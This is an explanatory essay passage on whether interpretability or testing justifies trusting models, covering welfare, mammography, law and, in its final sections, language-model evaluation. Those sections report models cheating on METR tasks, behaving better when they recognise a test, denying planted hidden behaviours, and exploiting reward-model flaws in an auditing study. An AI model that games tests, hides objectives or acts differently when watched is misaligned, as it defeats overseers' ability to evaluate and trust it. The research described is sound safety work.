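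The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. Those with a model practiced on ten apartments. For each of 12 new ones, they then guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high.

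People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, a direct test of whether they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow their model's advice more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs (*p* = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, because on those apartments the model was more accurate than the participants who adjusted its predictions.

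For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights, including the one that caused the mistake, corrected its inflated price less than people who didn't (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people, which divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the weights essentially disappeared. Both results fit the explanation and suggest a simple remedy, which is to have software flag unusual cases whether or not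 the model is readable.

The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and a doctor who is responsible for a patient might look harder. The participants also used the model on one case after another, while the pneumonia researchers were looking for flaws before anyone used the model, knew the subject, and had time to read the rules. The experiments are a good reason not to expect busy users to catch errors by reading weights, but they don't show that experts who inspect a model in advance will miss them.

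### What a weight does not mean

Experts can misread a model too. Suppose someone predicts patients' medical costs from the number of diagnoses, $x_1$, and the number of visits, $x_2$, with everything measured in standard deviations. Costs have a correlation of 0.5 with diagnoses and 0.7 with visits, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The weight that linear regression gives to diagnoses is

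$$w_1 = \frac{0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.8^2} \approx -0.17$$

Patients with more diagnoses cost more, but the weight on diagnoses is negative because, among patients with the same number of visits, those with more diagnoses cost slightly less. If the correlation between costs and diagnoses were 0.6 instead, as it might be at another hospital, the weight would be +0.11.

So a weight can change sign after a small change in the data. The sign barely affects the model's accuracy, because visits alone explain 49% of the variance in costs and adding diagnoses raises this to 50%. A change of sign is therefore not evidence that the disease works differently. The curves of an additive model have the same weakness when features are correlated.

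A readable weight also doesn't reveal the cause of the pattern behind it. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS models are for prediction only and can't guide policy, because they are not causal and don't account for how much harm different mistakes do. Their list shows that young men are often arrested again, but it can't show whether this is because of how they behave or how police treat them, which would call for different policies.

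### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and avoid discrimination. It chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city promised in the Dutch register of algorithms that Smart Check would make clear which data had led it to flag an application. Officials consulted outside experts and gave journalists several versions of the model.

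Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that the city ran for the journalists. The first version of the algorithm was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than Dutch applicants. The city then changed how heavily it weighted different past cases in training, which removed most of the gap, and tried the new version on live applications in 2023.

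The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023 and later explained that he would have found such bias very hard to justify.

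The excess of flags came from the training data, so reading the curves could not have prevented it. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. The data also lacked outcomes for people nobody had investigated, which is called the selective labels problem, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the number of flags but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

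Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, though chance may account for some of that gap. If the pilot had included 800 women and 800 men, and the true rate of wrong flags were one in ten for both, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. But the city couldn't rule out discrimination either. One of the managers, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing.

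Another dispute was about what "fair" should mean. The table gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

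The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistakes. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment can satisfy every measure at once if the share of applications that warrant investigation differs between groups. In these data, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of these applicants in each group, the third measure would be equal, but the second would be 12% for non-Dutch applicants and 16% for Dutch ones. Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, and that isn't a technical decision.

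The bias remained after the project ended because the city went back to using caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls this "a bit like no decision".

Some critics would have opposed even an accurate and unbiased version. A council of welfare recipients and advocates argued in 2022 that the experiment violated citizens' rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

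## Whether testing can replace understanding

Amsterdam could read every curve in its model but still needed a pilot to find out that the model didn't work. Some philosophers and doctors go further, arguing that nobody needs to understand a model if careful tests show that it gives good results.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Those who argue that testing can replace understanding point to ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and trials showed that the drugs helped, and that was reason enough to use them. A doctor's judgement can be just as opaque, for example when she guesses how a drug will affect a patient unlike those in the trials.

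Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because the treated group had more cancers and more deaths. Plausible theories can be wrong, so generally preferring models that doctors find plausible could lead to more deaths wherever those models are less accurate.

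The same argument leads to a different reading of the asthma rule. The rule correctly predicted deaths under the care that hospitals were giving, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, which nobody had tested it for. On this view, regulators should treat a model like a drug and approve it only for the uses in which tests have shown that it works.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that somebody notices when the tested task differs from the real one. In the pneumonia project, the researchers noticed because they read a rule. A trial that sent low-scoring patients home might also have revealed the problem, but only after patients with asthma had died.

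Patients' health also depends on what doctors do with a prediction, so a slightly less accurate model could do more good if doctors use it better. It is unclear whether they would, because in the experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights did not follow its good advice any more closely than people who couldn't.

### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the argument into a theory they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a black box's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not she can follow that process. In their example, hospital staff may trust a chemotherapy dose because the program that calculated it is reliable.

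Someone still has to establish that the process is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or an accident of its simplifications.
- The record of earlier successes and failures in building and running such systems.
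- The judgement of experts, which they consider especially important in medicine.

They also argue that explanations don't solve the problem. An explanation comes from a second program, built to show how the black box works. But the user can't see how the second program works either, so she needs a reason to trust that one too.

That objection is fair for post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to the three CORELS rules, which a person can read without a second program. Durán and Jongsma suggest that insisting on interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. That may be true for images, but interpretable models often lose little accuracy on tables of patient data.

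In one passage, however, they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that this seems to conflict with the claim that reliability doesn't require transparency.

Durán and Jongsma claim only that a model's reliability can justify believing its output. Suppose a reliable model detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent the infection, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the model and are trying to be safe, so its reliability doesn't show which choice is better. Véliz and colleagues add that a model that recommends treatments may contain hidden judgements about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. The patient can't question these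 judgements if neither she nor her doctor can see them.

A harder problem is that a model's reliability depends on the group of cases considered, and every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose a model is right for 95% of all patients, 99% of women and 80% of people over 85. A doctor cannot tell from any one of these figures how far to trust the model for a woman of 90. Testing every combination is impossible, because twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient define more than a million groups, and measuring accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 740 patients in each group, by Hoeffding's formula.

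### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 on more practical grounds. They argued that doctors can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sound, and that rigorous validation is a more direct way to achieve the safety that people hope explanations will provide. They still thought explanations were useful for studying a model's general behaviour.

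Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the choice between validation and explanation is a false dichotomy, because a hospital can demand both. They think the objection to explanations of individual predictions applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But if a prediction is based on health records and the explanation lists blood sugar, the doctor at least knows what that feature means.

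Cinà and colleagues also argue that trials are slow and expensive, that their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and that their results go out of date. An explanation could save money by exposing an implausible model before anyone starts a trial. This is a sensible use, since developers have time to investigate at that stage. But it doesn't mean that explanations protect patients once a model is in use, and the clinical experiments give little evidence that they do.

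### The MASAI trial

Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, is a strong example of a well-tested black box. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial there, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

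*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The detection rates in the first row come from the trial's earlier results, as given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

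| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 44% reduction in mammogram-reading work. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), but chance could explain the difference. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and the top of the interval falls just inside that limit, so the trial shows that the new procedure misses about as many cancers as the old one or fewer. Researchers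 would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. With as many interval cancers as the standard group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. About two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

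Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so about the same share in each must have had tumours. Yet doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. Either they found these extra cancers earlier than they otherwise would have, or the cancers would never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers would also tend to be small and contained. Later screening rounds could help settle this, because if AI mostly finds cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in those rounds.

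Even with these doubts, the trial is much better evidence than a held-out test. It measured what happened to women when radiologists and the program worked together, so the results include any harm from radiologists following bad suggestions. A health service with similar patients and the same procedure can reasonably adopt the program without knowing how the network reads a mammogram. But the service can't conclude that the program is equally good for every group of women, or that it would do as well if radiologists and the program divided the work differently.

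### When the software changes

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which the makers had already replaced when the final results appeared in January 2026. Hospitals could use version 2.1 from December 2024, a year before all the trial's participants had completed their follow-up.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of a model on 117,709 old examinations from two Norwegian screening centres. The examinations included 737 cancers that screening had found and 200 interval cancers. The newer version was better on average, with an AUC of 0.928 compared with 0.908 for the older one.

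| Change in score from version 1.7 to 2.1 | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Rose to 10 | 58 | 23 |
| Stayed at 10 | 631 | 66 |
| Stayed below 10 | 37 | 87 |
| Fell below 10 | 11 | 24 |

The new version raised 81 cancers to the top score and dropped 35 below it, a net gain of 46. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist, rather than two, would have read the mammograms of those 35 women. This might have changed nothing for most of the 24 with interval cancers, because two radiologists had already read their mammograms as normal. Ordinary screening had caught the cancers of the other 11. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that an update lowered the scores of such cancers and could not explain it.

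The update may well be an improvement, but the Norwegian data can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. The new version also gave the top score to 963 women whom doctors had called back and found healthy, up from 774. A new trial would settle the matter, but it would take years, and the software could be updated again before the trial ended.

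According to Véliz and colleagues, the main weakness of the comparison with aspirin is that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas developers can change a model at any time. Even an unchanged model can become wrong when circumstances change. In their example, a model correctly learns to flag patients who live near a toxic factory as likely to have serious cancer. After the factory closes, the model still flags people who live nearby, and surgeons remove tumours that would never have done harm. Those patients recover, so nobody notices the mistake. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

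### Local validation, silent trials and monitoring

*From bedside to bench* even claims that no tool can ever be "fully validated", because patients and treatments keep changing. But hospitals can do three things that a trial elsewhere can't replace.

A hospital can first validate the model on its own past patients. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen, and a local test can find this kind of difference. But a single hospital may have too few cases for a precise estimate. At MASAI's rates, a centre that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 80 cancers. If it measured a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish MASAI's result for AI-supported screening from its result for standard screening. The centre would also have to wait two years to count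 the interval cancers.

A hospital can then run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but staff don't see them. *AI as an intervention* recommends this because it shows how well the model works in real conditions without putting patients at risk. Past data may be tidier than live data, or may include facts that wouldn't yet be on record when the model has to make its prediction. *Artificial intelligence for vascular minimally invasive surgery* describes a model by Kwong and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.90 during development but 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent trial. After the team fixed the problems, its AUC was 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

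A silent trial also keeps the model's predictions from changing the outcomes they predict, because staff can't act on its output. For the same reason, it can't show whether doctors will use the model well.

After that, the hospital can monitor the model in use. It can track some things immediately, such as the average age of patients or the share of high scores, and others only when outcomes arrive. Averages and totals can hide many changes in individual scores. When Transpara changed versions, the number of interval cancers with the top score went from 90 to 89, even though 47 of the 200 cancers had moved into or out of that group.

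Monitoring also requires correct answers to check the model's predictions against. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis cases automatically using standard clinical criteria, which they acknowledge do not always match doctors' review of the records. A hospital that has to monitor thousands of patients can hardly avoid using such criteria in place of doctors' review.

The case for trusting tested black boxes relies on checks that many hospitals don't carry out. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 70.7% of the hospitals using machine learning in 2024 said they checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 56.9% said they checked for bias. Both figures were higher than in 2023, but only 58.1% said they evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. These self-reported figures don't show how thorough the checks were. *Clinical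 AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found no formal guidance for silent trials and little direct evidence of how hospitals adjust or retire models.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many in medicine, credit and welfare. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions covering the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires them to make human oversight possible, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output.

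Neither article requires an interpretable model in the sense used here. A company could argue that a black box with good documentation complies, and courts haven't yet decided how much a user must be able to interpret. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties under both articles to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

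Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only for the listed uses. A rejected welfare applicant could invoke it, but a woman whose mammogram was scored by a program generally could not. Because the right depends on the high-risk category, it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

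Europeans already have a related right under data-protection law. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company might comply by telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

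This resolves part of Rudin's worry, because the explanation has to describe what the company actually did. The decision can still be wrong, since a model can predict badly even when the explanation of it is accurate.

American law exempts some medical software from regulation partly because clinicians can understand its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from review as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify. A black box that fails this condition can still be sold if its maker satisfies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with evidence, as Transpara's maker did. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance, so that the maker doesn't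 need a new application for each change the plan covers.

A patient can therefore conclude little from a product's being legal. FDA clearance means that a regulator has looked at some evidence of safety and performance, though that evidence may be far weaker than a trial like MASAI provides. An exemption means that a clinician is supposed to be able to check the advice, but she may not have the time or skill.

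### Models without a fixed task

Transpara does one job on one kind of image, but a general-purpose language model answers medical questions, writes software and works for hours as an agent. Nobody can list all its uses, so a regulator can't approve it use by use, as it would a drug. Testers have to choose a sample of tasks and hope the results also hold for other tasks.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, summarises a model's performance on software and research tasks as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

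How METR counts cheating can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts at 16-hour tasks, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is below 16 hours. If it counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is well above 16 hours. In the second case, METR has to extrapolate to tasks longer than most in its collection, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

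A manager who wants the work done as intended should prefer the lower figure. But that figure may understate what the model can do, because an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. From these results, one could conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol can do some tasks that take people a working day, and that it sometimes cheats. They don't support a precise claim about how much longer a task it could complete.

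Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced o3's covert rule-breaking in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and models broke rules less often when they mentioned this. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

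Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *u* of real situations, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will see misbehaviour in a share

$$u\,(1-r)$$

of tests. If they run 3,000 tests and see none, they can normally be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the same result shows only that *u* is below 1%. If it recognises all of them, the result shows nothing about *u*. Testers rarely know *r*, and they can't learn it reliably by asking, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

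A network that reads mammograms, such as Transpara, can fail in a new hospital, but nothing in its training rewards it for behaving well under observation. The reliabilist's argument is therefore much stronger for Transpara than for a language model that may adapt to the test.

### Looking inside the network

If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, researchers could instead look for evidence in the network's internal calculations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Unlike the explanation methods described earlier, it tries to find the parts of the calculation that do a particular job.

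A single unit in a neural network rarely stands for a single concept. A network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction. With two units, it could represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit responds to all three, so its value alone doesn't reliably show which concept is present.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to recover the directions. It describes the network's internal values *x* as a sum of many possible directions, the columns of a matrix *D*, and uses as few as it can. In a common version, training minimises

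$$\|x - D f\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \qquad (f_i \ge 0)$$

where $f_i$ is the strength of feature *i*. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. In the example, the values (1, 0) could mean the first concept at strength 1. They could also mean the first at strength 2 and the others at strength 1, because the three directions add up to zero. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the simpler reading.

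Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most, so the name is only a guess. An active feature shows that the network represents something, but the network may not use it. For example, a network can encode which hospital an image came from without relying on that information. To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature's strength and see whether the output changes.

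In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether such tools help in an audit. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. For instance, the model had learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know this tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its parameters and training data succeeded, and the one that could only converse with it failed.

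The experiment shows that auditors with enough access can find a hidden objective that a team with less access missed. It is weaker evidence that sparse features are useful, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the scoring system's flaws. With only four teams, differences in skill may also have affected the results. And the auditors knew there was something to find, which people examining an ordinary model don't know.

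Google DeepMind's interpretability team published less encouraging results in the same year. The team tested whether sparse features or a linear probe of the network's internal values was better at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The probe did better, especially on kinds of message absent from its training data, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. This suggests that a simple probe may be the better safety monitor when the target is known and labelled examples are available. The result is weaker evidence about how to discover problems nobody has named, since a probe has to be trained to detect a particular target.

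Examining a model's internals can also help when the model may recognise that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to artificial or suspicious situations and suppressed them during tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, which supports the suspicion that recognising a test had improved its behaviour. The results don't give the true rate of misbehaviour, because suppressing a feature may disturb other parts of the model's calculation.

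In 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a larger comparison using AuditBench, their set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. The models deny the behaviour when asked. An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that examined the network's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that relied only on the model's inputs and outputs, particularly those that used other models to generate varied questions. Several tools that performed well when tested alone did little to help the agent.

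AuditBench gives no evidence that current tools for examining a model's internals can replace behavioural tests. The internals may still contain useful evidence, because a human expert might use the same tools better than the agent did. The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so an auditor's record on one set of models may not carry over to another.

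How reassuring a clean audit is depends on how often auditors find the problems that exist. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden problem, and auditors find 60% of such problems and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden problem falls from 10% to about 4%. If the auditors find only 30%, it falls to about 7%. Researchers can estimate these detection rates by planting problems in models and counting how many the auditors find, but a problem that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one.
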